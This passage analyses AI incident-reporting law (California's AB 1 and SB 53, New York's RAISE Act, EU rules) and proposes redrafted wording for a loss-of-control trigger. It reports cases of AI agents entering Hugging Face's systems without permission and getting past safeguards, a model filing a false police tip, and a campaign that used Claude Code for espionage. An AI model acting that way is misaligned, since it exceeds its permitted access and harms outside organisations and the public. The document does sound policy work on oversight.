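On 7 December, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill, AB 1, that would put some of this into law. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it would:

- make loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 reportable;
- shorten the deadline from fifteen days to 24 hours, and to one hour if lives are at imminent risk;
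- apply its strictest duties to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development;
- place state-assigned evaluators inside those companies;
- let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, including orders to disclose information about an incident.

The embedded evaluators could matter as much as the new definition, because they might see events that the company had classified as minor. The one-hour deadline is harder to justify. A company that has an hour to decide whether lives are at risk and make a phone call will probably either call about everything or miss the deadline.

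The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1 in *RTFB* (2026) but expects legislators to fix technical problems in it. Another bill, SB 27, would limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. The legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked for a change, but its version would cover only conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise confidential information.

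New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state opened its portal for developers in November. A proposed successor would give regulators more authority over model development, require independent audits and possibly limit computing resources, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). None of those measures would by itself change which events a developer must report. If California adopts AB 1 and New York keeps its current definition, the two states will no longer have the same reporting trigger.

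In the EU, the July amendments are already law. The Commission still has to finish its guidance on serious incidents and its review of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Guidance could clarify what "serious harm" means, but only legislators can add near misses to Article 3(49).

### Redrafting California's loss-of-control trigger

SB 53 requires a report of "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The following wording is an illustration of how a drafter could replace it:

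> A frontier developer shall notify the Office within 72 hours of having reason to believe that a foundation model it trained, without a person directing it to do so, (a) entered or altered another party's computer system without permission, or (b) got past the developer's own safeguards and would have entered or altered such a system without permission if something else had not stopped it. Events with the same apparent cause within six months may share one notice, which shall state how many there were. A full report is due 30 days later. Each quarter, the developer shall list any other unintended action by such a model that reached someone outside the company.

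The new text removes the injury requirement and replaces "loss of control" with facts that logs can show. It covers near misses, except those the developer's own safeguards stopped. It also applies to a frontier developer's smaller models, as SB 53's July 2025 draft did.

| Event | Current wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | No report, because nobody was injured | Notice within 72 hours |
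| False tip to the Philadelphia police | No report, because nobody was injured and the model may be too small | Entry in a quarterly list |
| Espionage campaign using Claude Code | No report, because nobody was injured and people were in control | No report, because people directed the model |

OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, so its notice to California would have been due by 24 July at the latest. It would have been due weeks before the attack if the irregular activity OpenAI detected in May gave it reason to believe that its agents had entered someone else's system. The words "to do so" are there to prevent OpenAI from objecting that its staff had directed the agents to hack, since the staff had not directed them to hack Hugging Face.

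The result is less satisfying for the police tip. Claude filled in a form that was open to anyone, so it did not enter a system without permission. Anthropic would have listed the event after the end of September, and the police would have learned of it no sooner than they did. For the police to learn of it sooner, the law would need a separate duty to tell the affected organisation promptly. It would also need some duty to search for such events, since most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip.

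The new wording still doesn't cover the espionage campaign. Deleting "without a person directing it to do so" would cover it, but would also cover every authorised security test that went slightly beyond its limits and every petty intrusion by a customer using a chatbot. A separate trigger for misuse would be more precise. It could require a notice when a developer finds that one group has used its model against ten or more organisations and broken into at least one. Anthropic would then have had to report the campaign, which had about thirty targets and succeeded against a few, but a customer's failed attempt to break into one website would not have to be reported.
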